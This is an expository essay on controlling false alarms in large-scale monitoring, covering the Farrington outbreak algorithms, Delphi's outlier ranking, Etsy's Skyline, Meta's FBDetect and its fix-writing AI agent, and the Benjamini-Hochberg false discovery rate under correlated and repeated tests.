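By 2012 the service's statisticians had concluded that the algorithm raised too many false alarms. In *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012) attributed this to the small number of baseline weeks and the drastic down-weighting of high past values. In the worked example, the algorithm reduces the weight of any past week with 15 or more cases, which is only about one standard deviation above the mean and happens in roughly 15% of ordinary weeks. Treating these weeks as outbreaks makes the estimates of μ₀ and φ too low, which makes the threshold too low as well.

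The revised algorithm uses all weeks from the past five years and models the seasons explicitly. It almost always includes a trend, and it reduces the weight of a week only if s exceeds 2.58, which corresponds to about 24 cases in the example. One version keeps the old formula for U, and another takes U from the negative binomial distribution, which is skewed and allows for clustered cases. The negative binomial version gives a threshold of 24 for the example organism, almost the same as before.

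To compare the versions, the statisticians needed to know when outbreaks had really occurred. Historical records don't settle that for small outbreaks, and simulated counts lack the peculiarities of real ones. For the 2016 comparison, Enki and colleagues therefore took real outbreaks out of the data and put them back in a different year:

1. They fitted a model with trend and season to an organism's whole history.
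2. They marked as an outbreak any week with more than two cases and a count over two standard deviations above expectation. For weeks next to a marked week, 1.5 standard deviations was enough.
3. They replaced the marked counts with random ordinary ones, refitted the model, and repeated the process until it marked no more weeks. The result was a baseline without outbreaks.
4. They subtracted this baseline from the real counts to isolate the outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by twelve months, and added them back to the baseline.

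Moving each outbreak kept it in its usual season but separated it from the weeks in which the marking method had found it. Without the move, the comparison would have been circular, because that method resembles the algorithms under test. The test series had a higher count than the real one in 94% of the weeks with a relocated outbreak.

The team started with 2,304 organisms that had at least eight years of data. Of these, 1,345 never had five cases within four weeks, so no version could flag them. The weekly false alarms in the table are the false positive rate multiplied by 959, the number of organisms remaining.

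| Algorithm | False positive rate | False alarms a week | Outbreaks detected | Detected, weighted by number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.63% | 15.6 | 57% | 70.7% |
| Revised, old formula for U | 0.87% | 8.3 | 53% | 67.3% |
| Revised, negative binomial | 0.76% | 7.3 | 51% | 67.4% |

The revision with the negative binomial threshold would thus cut false alarms from about 810 a year to 380. Many of the 3,303 organisms are too rare to flag, so multiplying the rates by the full number would overstate the false alarms, giving 54 and 25 a week. If the original algorithm flagged about 20 organisms a week in practice and 16 of them were false alarms, roughly four-fifths of its flags were false. This is only a rough estimate, since the two figures come from different data.

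The revised versions raised fewer false alarms but missed more outbreaks. The difference was small for long outbreaks. All three versions detected between 81% and 83% of outbreaks that lasted seven weeks or more, but only about half of those that lasted a single week. When an outbreak lasted eleven weeks or more, the original version took 1.3 weeks on average to detect it, and the revised versions took over 2.4 weeks.

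Enki and colleagues concluded that the large reduction in false alarms outweighed the slightly lower detection rate. They also scored each version's implied weekly outbreak probabilities with a rule that rewards accuracy and gives more weight to high counts. Both revised versions scored about 5% higher than the original. The version with the old formula for U did marginally better than the negative binomial version, which surprised the team. Public Health England, which then ran the system, nevertheless adopted the negative binomial version.

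The false positive rates are probably too low. The procedure treats nearly every count more than two standard deviations above expectation as an outbreak, even when it is only noise. This removes the weeks most likely to cause false alarms from the baseline. It also means that some of the "outbreaks" are chance peaks, which do no harm if missed. The comparison between the three versions is more reliable than the rates because all three were tested on the same data. Enki and colleagues acknowledged that the test data would favour all three over a fundamentally different kind of algorithm.

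The designers wanted error rates to be about the same for rare and common organisms, but the false positive rate rose substantially with the baseline count. Common organisms therefore take up more places in the ranking than they should. Even so, organisms with one to four cases a week produced the most false alarms, because there were so many such organisms.

### Daily data and the method's later use

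The revised algorithm, now usually called Farrington Flexible, spread beyond the weekly national scan. Public Health England applied it to resistant bacteria in individual hospital trusts, and Germany's Robert Koch Institute uses a modified form. *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems*, a study of the European Union, lists the original and revised methods among the most widely used. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a daily version that the UK Health Security Agency, Public Health England's successor, used in England during the Covid-19 epidemic.

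Weekly laboratory counts are slow because the median delay between taking a sample and reporting the result is typically one to four weeks, depending on the organism. Public Health England therefore also monitored symptoms such as cough, fever and diarrhoea, using data from family doctors, a telephone helpline and emergency departments. By 2019 this *syndromic surveillance* covered over 12,000 series a day. Its software, RAMMIE, predicts each day's count with a regression model and raises an alert when the actual count is too high.

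Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, tested RAMMIE and Farrington Flexible on 16 kinds of simulated series. RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier, partly because Farrington Flexible used seven-day totals, which dilute a sudden rise. But RAMMIE's false positive rate was 4.7% a day, and Farrington Flexible's was 1.9%. If the 12,000 real series behaved like the simulated ones, RAMMIE would raise about 560 false alarms a day and Farrington Flexible about 230. These figures include alerts during simulated seasonal epidemics, which the study did not count as outbreaks to detect but a health service might well want to know about. A team assesses the alerts and acts on only a small proportion.

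### Does ranking only move the threshold?

A critic could object that a ranked list without an error guarantee replaces a statistical threshold with the reviewers' capacity, which has no connection with the rate of false alarms or missed outbreaks. If the reviewers can check 20 organisms a week and always take the top 20, then all 20 are false alarms in a week with no outbreaks, and in a week with 40 outbreaks they miss at least 20, however strong the evidence.

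The English system partly avoids this because it also requires a score of at least 1. At the revised algorithm's measured error rate, a week without outbreaks would produce about seven alerts and leave the other places on the list empty. The limit still applies in busy weeks, but a guarantee would not remove it because the reviewers could still check only 20 organisms. A guarantee would also not remove the limit set by a fixed budget for reviewing AI agents' work.

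Without a ranking, a large number of alerts can make the threshold useless. Coletta and Zhou (2019) report in *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* that the US national syndromic surveillance system produced about 35,000 alerts a week, so many that practitioners frequently ignored them altogether.

Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects public health data, had similar trouble and turned to ranking. Joshi, Townes and colleagues (2024) found in *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* that existing methods gave the highest possible priority to between 14,000 and 20,000 of the 3 to 4 million data points that arrived each day. The number of tests explains much of this. Delphi had at most 300 days of history for each stream, and an ordinary new value has a 1 in 301 chance of being more extreme than 300 earlier ones.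 About 10,000 to 13,000 points a day would therefore tie for the highest priority by chance alone.

To break the ties, the group compares each point with a larger reference set. For each type of data, the software divides the regions into 369 groups of neighbours and takes the most extreme score in each group on each of 28 nearby days, giving about 10,000 reference values. If a badly calibrated detector constantly produces high scores in some regions, those scores enter the reference set, so a new point has to be more extreme to stand out. Experts using the ranking reported finding points worth investigating 9.1 times faster than before.

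*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) gives a further argument for ranking. When reviewers opened a batch of threshold alerts and found nothing interesting, they could not tell whether the day was calm or the threshold was wrong. With a ranked list, they start with the most extreme cases and stop when the entries no longer seem worth their time, so the cut-off can vary from day to day with what they find.

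Delphi's reviewers recorded events 54 times faster with the new system than by searching charts by hand, the method they had returned to after giving up on alerts. The new system was about five times faster than a bare ranked list, so a good part of the gain came from its better interface. The study measured only what the reviewers found, not what they missed further down the list. Unless someone also checks a random sample of the lower entries, a health service can't tell how many outbreaks it misses because it has too few reviewers.

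## Software monitoring at Etsy and Meta, by voting and by successive filters

Etsy also had more metrics than its staff could review. In 2013, when it had 150 engineers and 250,000 metrics, it released Kale, a set of open-source tools for checking every metric automatically. Kale ran several detectors on each metric and combined their results by vote. FBDetect, which Meta uses to monitor about 800,000 time series, instead passes each suspected change through successive filters. Meta has published much more than Etsy about how well its system works.

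### Etsy's voting detectors

Skyline, the part of Kale that detected anomalies, had to work without anyone choosing a model or threshold for each metric. Its basic rule, given by Stanway and Cowie (2013) in *Bring the Noise*, was that a metric is anomalous if its latest value is more than three standard deviations above its moving average. If the noise were normally distributed and the rule also covered values that far below the average, it alone would raise 675 false alarms each time Skyline checked 250,000 metrics. Skyline therefore reported a metric only if most of its detectors flagged it. Etsy still expected false alarms and, according to *Introducing Kale*, chose to "err on the side of noise" because engineers could easily scroll past a few extra graphs.

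Voting works very well if the detectors make independent errors. If nine such detectors each have a false positive rate of 0.27%, the chance that at least five are wrong about the same metric at the same time is about 2 in 100 billion. With one vote a minute on each of 250,000 metrics, that is one false alarm every five months. If all nine always make the same errors, voting changes nothing and the system raises 675 false alarms a minute.

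Skyline's detectors were much closer to the second case. Skyline's *Source code for analyzer.algorithms*, from a later version with essentially the same core, contains nine detectors, and eight of them judge only the latest one to three values. Five use a limit of three standard deviations and differ mainly in what they measure the distance from, such as the average of the whole series, a moving average or a fitted line. These five alone form a majority, and a large spike will usually trigger them all. Even if only half of each detector's false alarms came from spikes that also triggered the others, voting could at best halve the false alarms. Voting mainly removes errors that only one method makes, such as when a slow trend misleads one detector.

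By 2015, Clegg had concluded that voting and the automatic silencing of repeated alerts had each helped only a little. The detectors also focused too much on single extreme values, so a vote among them would miss a metric that started to oscillate, stopped oscillating or changed its whole distribution without leaving its usual range. Many of the changes Skyline did detect were real but harmless. Skyline's *A brief history*, by a later maintainer, quotes a user who ran the program on 100,000 metrics and got 10,000 anomalies.

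Clegg proposed sending alerts only for metrics that describe the business or its users, and consulting the others when looking for the cause of a problem. If only 250 of the 250,000 metrics could raise an alert, the same threshold would produce a thousandth as many false alarms. But a fault would go unnoticed until it affected one of those 250 metrics.

### Why Meta measures subroutines instead of whole services

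FBDetect looks for *regressions*, which are lasting drops in a program's performance, usually caused by new code or configuration. Its busiest workload is FrontFaaS, a platform that runs PHP code on more than half a million servers. Tens of thousands of developers write this code and make thousands of changes every working day. A 0.005% increase in processor use across half a million servers wastes the equivalent of 25 servers. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reports about 800 regressions a year on Meta's serverless platform, with a median size of 0.048%. About a tenth are between 0.005% and 0.01%, and together these would waste around 4,000 servers.

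A whole service's processor use fluctuates far too much to reveal such small changes, so FBDetect measures each *subroutine*, a named piece of code that performs one task. About once a minute, each FrontFaaS server records which subroutines are active, including those that have called another subroutine and are waiting for it to finish. A subroutine that appears in 8 of 100 of these samples has a share of 8%. Each subroutine's share over time is a stream.

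This replaces one test per service with thousands, which would normally make false alarms worse. The gain comes from lower noise. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FBDetect*, derive the smallest change that a test can detect as approximately

Δ = T × √(s²/n).

Here s² is the variance of the measurements, n is the number of samples after the change, and T is the threshold in standard deviations of the average. Suppose a service consists of k independent subroutines with equal variances. Since the variances of independent quantities add, each subroutine has 1/k of the service's variance, and its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √k. Yoon and colleagues estimate k as 12,048 for FrontFaaS, so the noise is about 110 times smaller for a subroutine than for the whole service. A regression in a single subroutine has the same absolute size at both levels.

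Yoon and colleagues' model does not include the extra tests, but the Bonferroni correction gives the higher T they require. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, a single one-sided test needs a T of 1.64. With 12,048 tests, α is 0.05/12,048, or about 4 in a million, and T is 4.5.

| Number of subroutines, k | Reduction in noise, √k | Threshold T for a 5% chance of any false alarm | Reduction in the smallest detectable regression |
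|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.58 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.29 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.89 | 13 |
| 12,048 | 110 | 4.46 | 40 |

The threshold rises by a factor of only 2.7, so FBDetect could detect regressions about 40 times smaller. Meta would need about 1,600 times as many samples to detect regressions that small by measuring the whole service. Splitting continues to help as k grows because the threshold increases only roughly with the square root of the logarithm of k.

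Yoon and colleagues also simulated a service with 1,000 subroutines. To see a regression of 0.005%, they had to average data from 50 million servers when measuring the whole service, but from only 50,000 when measuring a subroutine. The simulation did not correct for the extra tests. By the calculation above, correcting for them would require about 5.6 times as many samples, or 280,000 servers, which is still feasible for Meta.

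### Where the calculation fails

Real subroutines differ in size. In four hours, half a million servers with one sample a minute produce 120 million samples, and a regression of 0.005% adds 6,000 samples to the subroutine it affects. A typical FrontFaaS subroutine has a share of 0.0083%, so it appears in about 10,000 samples, with a standard deviation of about 100, and an increase of 6,000 is 60 standard deviations. A subroutine with a share of 20% appears in 24 million samples, with a standard deviation of about 4,400, so the same increase is only 1.4 standard deviations. These figures include only sampling noise, and changes in traffic add more. The benefit therefore depends on the regression occurring in a small subroutine. In one real case, a change added 0.008% to a subroutine that had previously used 0.005%.

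The figure of 12,048 is a rough estimate. Yoon and colleagues obtained it by dividing 100% by the typical share of 0.0083%, which assumes that the shares add up to 100%. They add up to more, because a subroutine's share includes the time spent in the subroutines it calls.

Subroutines are also not independent, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. If they tend to rise and fall together, the calculation understates the benefit, because much of the service's noise comes from the shared movement and each subroutine has less than 1/k of the total variance. If one subroutine tends to fall when another rises, the calculation overstates the benefit, because these movements cancel out in the total and appear only in the parts. Programmers routinely cause such movements by moving code from one subroutine to another, so measuring the parts creates a kind of false alarm that does not exist for the whole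 service.

A regression can also slow every subroutine by the same proportion. Their shares then do not change, so FBDetect can find the regression only in a metric for the whole service, such as throughput. Tests that pool many streams are better suited to finding small effects spread across them. Meta has had similar trouble with software for training AI models, where a regression often does not show up in any particular subroutine. It now feeds the results of regular benchmarks to FBDetect, which looks for regressions and lists the changes that could have caused them. In one case the list had 11,769 changes. ServiceLab, Meta's system for testing software before release, found the one responsible with 25 experiments by repeatedly dividing the list.

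### From 3.96 million change points to 210 reports

To find small regressions on FrontFaaS, FBDetect runs every two hours and compares the latest data with the previous ten days. An algorithm looks for the most likely moment at which a series' average changed, called a *change point*, and a statistical test accepts it if the p-value is below 0.01. This is a loose threshold for so many series. If the test were run on 100,000 unchanged series every two hours, chance alone would produce 360,000 change points a month. There would be more if the test did not account for the algorithm picking the most favourable moment in each series.

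FBDetect leaves most of the work to later filters, as Kepler's search did. Wang and colleagues counted what was left after each step in one month of monitoring FrontFaaS for sudden changes:

| Step | Remaining | Removed by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Change points detected | 3,960,000 | – |
| Discard changes that go away | 10,850 | 99.7% |
| Discard seasonal changes | 8,460 | 22% |
| Discard changes below the size threshold | 5,150 | 39% |
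| Merge repeated detections of the same change | 4,600 | 11% |
| Merge similar changes in related subroutines | 1,120 | 76% |
| Discard shifts of cost between subroutines | 650 | 42% |
| Merge across types of metric and time periods | 210 | 68% |

The filters that discard changes reduce the total by a factor of about 1,300, and the filters that merge duplicates reduce it by a further factor of 14. The faster filters run first, so the slower ones process fewer cases.

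Server failures, maintenance, software updates and surges in traffic can all shift a metric for seconds or hours. Meta's engineers needed three attempts to filter out these temporary shifts reliably. The first version looked for a later change in the opposite direction that was large enough to cancel the original one, but it discarded real regressions if the metric dipped briefly afterwards. The second looked for a downward trend and checked whether the metric had returned to an earlier level. But if the earlier period contained a spike, a real regression looked normal by comparison.

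The current version divides the range of values into 20 bands and treats a band as normal only if it contains at least 3% of the data, so a brief spike no longer counts as normal. It keeps a change if most of the new values are outside the normal bands and not merely below them. It also keeps a change that is large, shows a lasting trend and is still present in the last few data points.

For ordinary noise, this filter acts as a second test on new data, which a chance fluctuation is unlikely to pass. It adds a delay, because FBDetect uses another six hours of data to check whether a small regression on FrontFaaS persists. A second configuration runs every 30 minutes without this extra period, but checks only for regressions of at least 3%.

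**Seasonal changes.** If a series has a regular cycle, the software estimates the cycle and subtracts it. It then compares the medians before and after the change point and discards the change if the difference is small relative to the remaining noise.

The size threshold removes changes of less than 0.005 percentage points of processor use. Some of these may be real, but Meta considers them too small to investigate. Almost any difference becomes statistically significant with enough samples, so a p-value can't show whether a change is large enough to investigate.

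**Duplicates.** FBDetect can find the same change in several successive runs because the periods it examines overlap. When one subroutine slows down, the share of processor time also rises for every subroutine that calls it. FBDetect groups changes that have similar shapes and names and the same recent code changes as possible causes. It reports one change from each group, chosen mainly by size. A slower comparison then merges groups from different periods or different kinds of metric, such as processor use and throughput.

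**Cost shifts.** If a programmer moves code from subroutine A to subroutine B, B's share of processor use rises although the service as a whole does no more work. FBDetect therefore also adds up the processor use of related subroutines, such as those in the same class (a unit of program code) or those that the same code change modified. If the total has hardly changed, it discards the supposed regression. The group must not be too large, because normal fluctuations in a group with 20% of processor use would hide an increase of 0.005%.

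Wang and colleagues report that 34% of regressions turn out to be cost shifts. That figure combines several workloads, including AdServing, a group of advertising services for which FBDetect skips the cost-shift check. Where the check ran, it removed 44% of regressions. Measuring subroutines therefore produces a substantial number of false alarms through cost shifts, which the Bonferroni calculation does not include.

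### Why a stricter threshold would not replace the filters

A lower significance level would remove ordinary noise, but a server failure can move a metric by many standard deviations and pass any reasonable threshold. A cost shift is a real and permanent change in the stream. In both cases the test correctly detects a change in the average, and the error is treating that change as a regression.

The nominal significance level is also unreliable. ServiceLab regularly compares two copies of the same software, so any significant difference between them is a false positive. Wang and colleagues examined two months of these results for 6,783 metrics. The median metric had a false positive rate of 0.6%, but a tenth of the metrics had rates of at least 40%, and one in a hundred had rates of at least 64%. If ServiceLab tested all metrics equally often, the worst tenth produced at least 13 times as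 many false positives as the half with the lowest rates. Noise is presumably worse in live software, which runs under less controlled conditions than ServiceLab. The Bonferroni correction would divide the nominal significance level, which for these metrics has little connection with the actual false positive rate.

The disadvantage of the filters is that nobody can calculate their combined error rate in advance, so Meta can only measure it. Each filter depends on settings that Meta's engineers chose by experience, and its effect depends on what the earlier filters let through.

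### How many reports were true

In the month of the evaluation, developers received 217 reports of regressions on FrontFaaS. This total differs slightly from the one in the table because it comes from a separate count, and the table excludes gradual changes. Developers gave a clear verdict on only 70 of the reports, judging 49 true and 21 false, a precision of 70%. They marked another 123 as resolved without saying whether the regression was real, and did not act on the remaining 24.

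If all the reports without a verdict were false, precision would be 23%, and if all were true, it would be 90%. Precision is probably well above 23%. For 24 of the resolved reports, developers confirmed the cause that FBDetect suggested, and others matched regressions that another Meta tool recorded. But some disappeared without explanation.

Meta later used a language model to read developers' comments on 1,278 reports that had no verdict yet. It labeled 190 as regressions that developers had fixed, 109 as regressions that they had expected or decided not to fix, and 84 as false reports. The rest had gone away or were unclear. By this count, 78% of the reports with a clear label were true, but the figure falls to 50% if a report is useful only when it leads to a fix. When Wang and colleagues compared the model's labels with developers' own, about 80% of the "fixed" and "will not fix" labels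 were right, as were 97% of the "cost shift" labels.

Little of the remaining error seems to come from chance. Of the 21 false reports, 15 were cost shifts, one was a duplicate, one was a temporary spike and four had other causes. The false reports were also larger than the true ones at the median, with an increase of 0.062% compared with 0.048%, and the largest was over 15%. False alarms from noise would tend to be small, because small chance fluctuations are much more common than large ones.

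Yoon and colleagues calculate that a FrontFaaS developer has to investigate a report only once every four years on average, and a false one about once every 13 years. This is partly because Meta has many people to share the work. Etsy had about 1,700 metrics per engineer, whereas FBDetect's 800,000 series would come to 80 per developer if divided among even 10,000 developers.

### A false positive rate of 0.00088 and 31 false reports in 107

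Another test compared FBDetect with EGADS, a set of anomaly detectors from Yahoo. Meta's researchers chose 107 series in which FBDetect had reported a regression and about 35,000 in which it had not. They inspected the 107 by hand and found that 76 of the regressions were real and 31 were false. The false positive rate was 31/35,031 = 0.00088, but 31 of the 107 reports, or 29%, were false.

Both figures are calculated from the same 31 false reports, the first as a share of all unchanged series and the second as a share of all series with a report. Only 76 of about 35,100 series (0.2%) had a known regression. At that base rate, a detector that wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand unchanged series still produces two false reports for every five true ones.

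The false positive rate also depends on how many series without a report the researchers included. If they had included 350,000 instead of 35,000, the same 31 errors would have given a rate of about 0.00009, even though FBDetect would have been no more useful.

EGADS did much worse. Meta's researchers set a maximum false positive rate of about 0.02, because above that more than 90% of investigations would be futile. Only one of the three EGADS detectors could meet this limit, and it missed 84% of the regressions. It would have reported about 12 real regressions and roughly 700 false ones. But the comparison favours FBDetect, because the test counted as real only the regressions that FBDetect had already found. Any real regression that EGADS detected and FBDetect missed would have counted as a false positive.

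### When two systems agree and are both wrong

ServiceLab also looks for regressions, but before the code is released. Wang and colleagues examined 486 cases in which both systems had reported the same code change. In 482 of them, developers had ignored ServiceLab's warning and released the software. Later review found that 262 of these cases were real regressions and 220 were false alarms, often because both systems had mistaken a cost shift for a regression.

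Agreement between two systems is weak evidence when they share a source of error, as with Skyline's detectors. In this group, 46% of reports were false, but that rate does not apply to all joint warnings. If developers had heeded ServiceLab and corrected the code, FBDetect would not have detected the regression, so the sample consists almost entirely of warnings that developers chose to ignore. Developers were right to ignore 220 of the warnings and wrong to ignore 262. Wang and colleagues argue that false positives make people distrust a tool and overlook its correct warnings too.

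### The evidence on missed regressions

A system that discards all but one in 19,000 change points could easily also discard real regressions. To check, Wang and colleagues looked at the only four serious performance problems that Meta had recorded on FrontFaaS in 2023. FBDetect had reported two of them, but developers did not act in time. In the third case, a developer had not connected the relevant metric to FBDetect. The fourth was a capacity problem unrelated to code or configuration.

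The researchers also searched three years of incidents across the company and found one that FBDetect had missed because the cost-shift filter had discarded a real regression. A large service then failed on 0.015% of requests. Meta has since adjusted the filter.

This is reasonable evidence that FBDetect seldom misses a regression large enough to cause an incident. It provides almost no information about regressions of 0.005% or 0.05%, which are the main reason for having such a sensitive system. On a platform with half a million servers, a 0.005% regression adds a need for 25 more, and nobody opens an incident for that. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if FBDetect misses a tiny regression, developers are unlikely to notice it either.

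The comparison with EGADS nevertheless assumes that FBDetect missed nothing. If only one in a thousand of the 35,000 series without a report contained a real regression, FBDetect would have missed 35, and its detection rate would fall from 100% to 68%. The false positive rate would hardly change.

Meta could add slowdowns of known size to recorded series, as Kepler's team did with artificial transits, then run all the filters and count how many of the slowdowns pass. The test would have to include slowdowns that coincide with server failures or with code moving between subroutines, because the filters are most likely to discard a real regression in those cases. The published evaluation does not include such a test.

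### AI agents that write the fix

In April 2026, Meta wrote that FBDetect was catching thousands of regressions a week. By then, developers' time had become the main constraint. Developers often either reverted the code change that caused a regression, which delayed their work, or ignored the regression and accepted the extra cost.

Meta has therefore added an AI agent to FBDetect. Once the system has traced a regression to a code change, the agent looks up the affected subroutines and the lines that changed. It then follows written guidance based on the experience of Meta's engineers. If extra logging has slowed a program, for example, the guidance may be to record only a sample of events. The agent writes a correction and sends it to the author of the original change for review. Meta says automated diagnosis can reduce about ten hours of investigation to about 30 minutes. At 2,000 regressions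 a week, that would reduce the number of full-time engineers needed from 500 to 25.

The agent can start only if FBDetect has identified a cause. In the earlier evaluation, FBDetect suggested causes for 75 of the 217 reports, and developers confirmed 71 of them. But a known cause does not prove that the regression is real. A cost shift is also caused by an identifiable change, the one that moved the code, and an agent that overlooks this may try to optimise code that uses no more resources than before. The developer who made the change then has to recognise the mistake during review. Meta has not reported how many of the agent's corrections developers accept, or how many of those corrections respond to false reports.

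Faster investigation could also justify looser filters. If a false report takes half an hour to resolve instead of ten hours, the same staff can handle twenty times as many, and FBDetect could keep some of the doubtful changes it now discards. This would be worthwhile only if enough of those changes are real regressions, and Meta has not measured how many are.

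## Controlling the share of alerts that are false

Meta learned what share of its reports were false only after developers had judged them. Some statistical procedures limit the expected value of this share, called the false discovery rate (FDR), in advance and without labelled examples of real faults, but they work only if the p-values are accurate.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed this limit because they saw faults in the usual practice of limiting the chance of even one false alarm. Their procedure starts from m p-values and a target q for the FDR:

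1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with a limit of kq/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Raise alerts for the k streams with the smallest p-values. If no p-value meets its limit, raise none.

Here is the procedure for ten streams and a target of 5%, next to the Bonferroni correction:

| Rank k | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Alert |
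|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Both |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini-Hochberg only |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Benjamini-Hochberg only |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Benjamini-Hochberg only |
| 7 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.035 | Benjamini-Hochberg only |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.005 | 0.040 | Neither |
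| 9 | 0.46 | 0.005 | 0.045 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.050 | Neither |

Bonferroni flags three streams and Benjamini-Hochberg flags seven. Benjamini-Hochberg flags every stream up to the last rank whose p-value meets its limit. If the fifth p-value were 0.027, above its limit of 0.025, the procedure would still flag the fifth stream because the seventh p-value meets its limit.

An uncorrected threshold of 5% would flag the same seven streams. If the fleet gained 90 more streams, all with p-values above 0.05, every Benjamini-Hochberg limit would shrink to a tenth of its previous value and the procedure would flag only two streams, while the uncorrected threshold would still flag seven.

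Benjamini-Hochberg improves most on Bonferroni when many streams change at once. Suppose 100 of 10,000 independent streams shift by four standard deviations in the same minute, and the tests are two-sided. With a target of 10%, Benjamini-Hochberg catches about 74 of them and adds about 8 false alerts, while Bonferroni at the same 10% catches about 34. If only one stream has shifted, either method has about one chance in three of catching it, because the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for the smallest p-value, q/m, is the Bonferroni threshold.

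### Why the false share stays below the target

The proof relies on the limits rising in proportion to the number of alerts. For one unchanged stream, let R be the number of alerts that the procedure would raise if this stream's p-value were 0. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) uses this replacement because R then depends only on the other streams. The stream triggers an alert exactly when its real p-value is at most Rq/m, and in that case the total number of alerts is R.

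If the p-value is accurate and independent of the others, the stream's chance of raising a false alert is Rq/m. That alert would make up 1/R of all alerts, so the stream adds (Rq/m) × (1/R) = q/m to the expected false share, whatever R is. When there are more alerts, a false one is more likely but makes up a proportionally smaller share of the total.

Adding up the contributions of the m₀ unchanged streams gives an FDR of q × m₀/m. If three of the ten streams in the example are unchanged, the FDR is 1.5%. *Multiple testing* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that m₀ is usually unknown, so a user can rely only on the FDR being at most 5%.

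### What happens when streams are correlated

The proof fails if an unchanged stream's p-value is related to the number of alerts elsewhere. The guarantee still holds under *positive regression dependence*, which means roughly that a higher p-value on an unchanged stream never makes high p-values on other streams less likely. Normally distributed metrics with no negative correlations between them satisfy this condition if the software tests only for high values.

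For any other kind of dependence, a user can divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. In the ten-stream example the sum is 2.9, and the corrected procedure flags only three streams, as Bonferroni does. For 10,000 streams the sum is 9.8, so guaranteeing that the expected share of false alerts is at most 10% requires running the procedure at about 1%.

Many monitoring systems test for both high and low values. For twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the uncorrected procedure kept the FDR within its target for such tests on correlated, normally distributed data. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with an example that the language model GPT-5.6 Pro produced after about 90 minutes. In the example, a shared influence pushes the unchanged streams one way and the changed streams the other, and the FDR exceeds 1.04% when the target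 is 1%.

*How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) gives worse cases, in which a target of 10% leads to an FDR of at least 12.1% for tests in both directions and 15.2% for tests in one direction. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) proves an upper bound that does not depend on the number of streams. If the noise is jointly normal, running the two-directional procedure at 0.75% guarantees an FDR of at most 10% for any correlations. This improves on dividing the target by the sum only for fleets of more than about 330,000 streams.

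As in the simulations by Kanduri and colleagues, correlation affects the false share in individual batches more than it affects the average. In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) simulated batches of 10,000 tests, a tenth of them with a real effect, with a target false share of 10%. The average false share was about 9%, as the theory predicts, whether or not the tests were correlated. But the standard deviation of the false share across batches rose from 1.1 percentage points for independent tests to 5.2 points when the typical correlation was only 0.1. An operator who sees one batch therefore knows much less about its false share than the target suggests.

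*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports larger errors in a test on road traffic data. With a target of 5%, 7.2% of alerts were false on artificial anomalies and 8.9% on documented events. Dividing q by the sum reduced these shares to 4.1% and 3.8%, but it also reduced the share of anomalies found from 76% to 72%. The study attributes the excess false alerts to correlation. But Lei's constructions reach only 6.3% and 8.1% at the same target, so inaccurate p-values or chance may also have contributed to the 8.9%.

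### A guarantee that starts afresh every minute

Benjamini and Hochberg designed their procedure for a single batch of tests. A monitoring system runs a new batch every minute, and in most minutes nothing is wrong. In such a minute every alert is false, so the FDR is the chance of at least one alert. A target of 10% therefore permits false alerts in a tenth of all healthy minutes, or 144 minutes in a day with no faults. If the streams are independent and the p-values exact, the procedure reaches this limit, and on 10,000 healthy streams it raises about 178 false alerts a day, mostly one at a time.

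That is far below the 38,900 a day from thresholds at three standard deviations, but false alerts still far outnumber real ones. In the fleet described earlier, with ten faults a day that each move one metric by four standard deviations for one minute, the procedure catches three or four faults a day. About 98% of the day's alerts are therefore false, even though the FDR is at most 10% in every minute. The two figures differ because the FDR averages over all minutes and counts each minute without alerts as a false share of zero, while the 98% is a share of the alerts engineers receive.

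Lowering the target reduces false alerts, but it gives up the procedure's advantage. To have a false alert in only one healthy minute a week, the team would have to set q to 1/10,080. The limit for the smallest p-value is then about 1 in 100 million, the same as the Bonferroni threshold for one false alarm a week. Benjamini-Hochberg has a looser threshold only for the second and later alerts in the same minute.

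*Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) describes a target that takes the base rate π into account:

q′ = q / (1 + (1 − q)/(mπ)).

The fleet has ten faults in 1,440 minutes, so mπ, the average number of faults per minute, is 0.0069. For an overall false share of 10%, q′ is 0.077%. This limit produces about 1.1 false alerts a day, which would be 10% of the total if the system caught all ten faults. But the limit is so strict that the system catches fewer than one fault a day, so more than half of the alerts are false. The team would also have to know the base rate in advance.

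### P-values from normal examples

The p-values so far have been exact, which requires knowing the distribution of the noise. A team that doesn't know it can compute *conformal p-values* by counting how many of n scores recorded in normal operation are at least as extreme as the new score. These p-values can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so when n is too small, even the most extreme scores can fail to meet the Benjamini-Hochberg limits.

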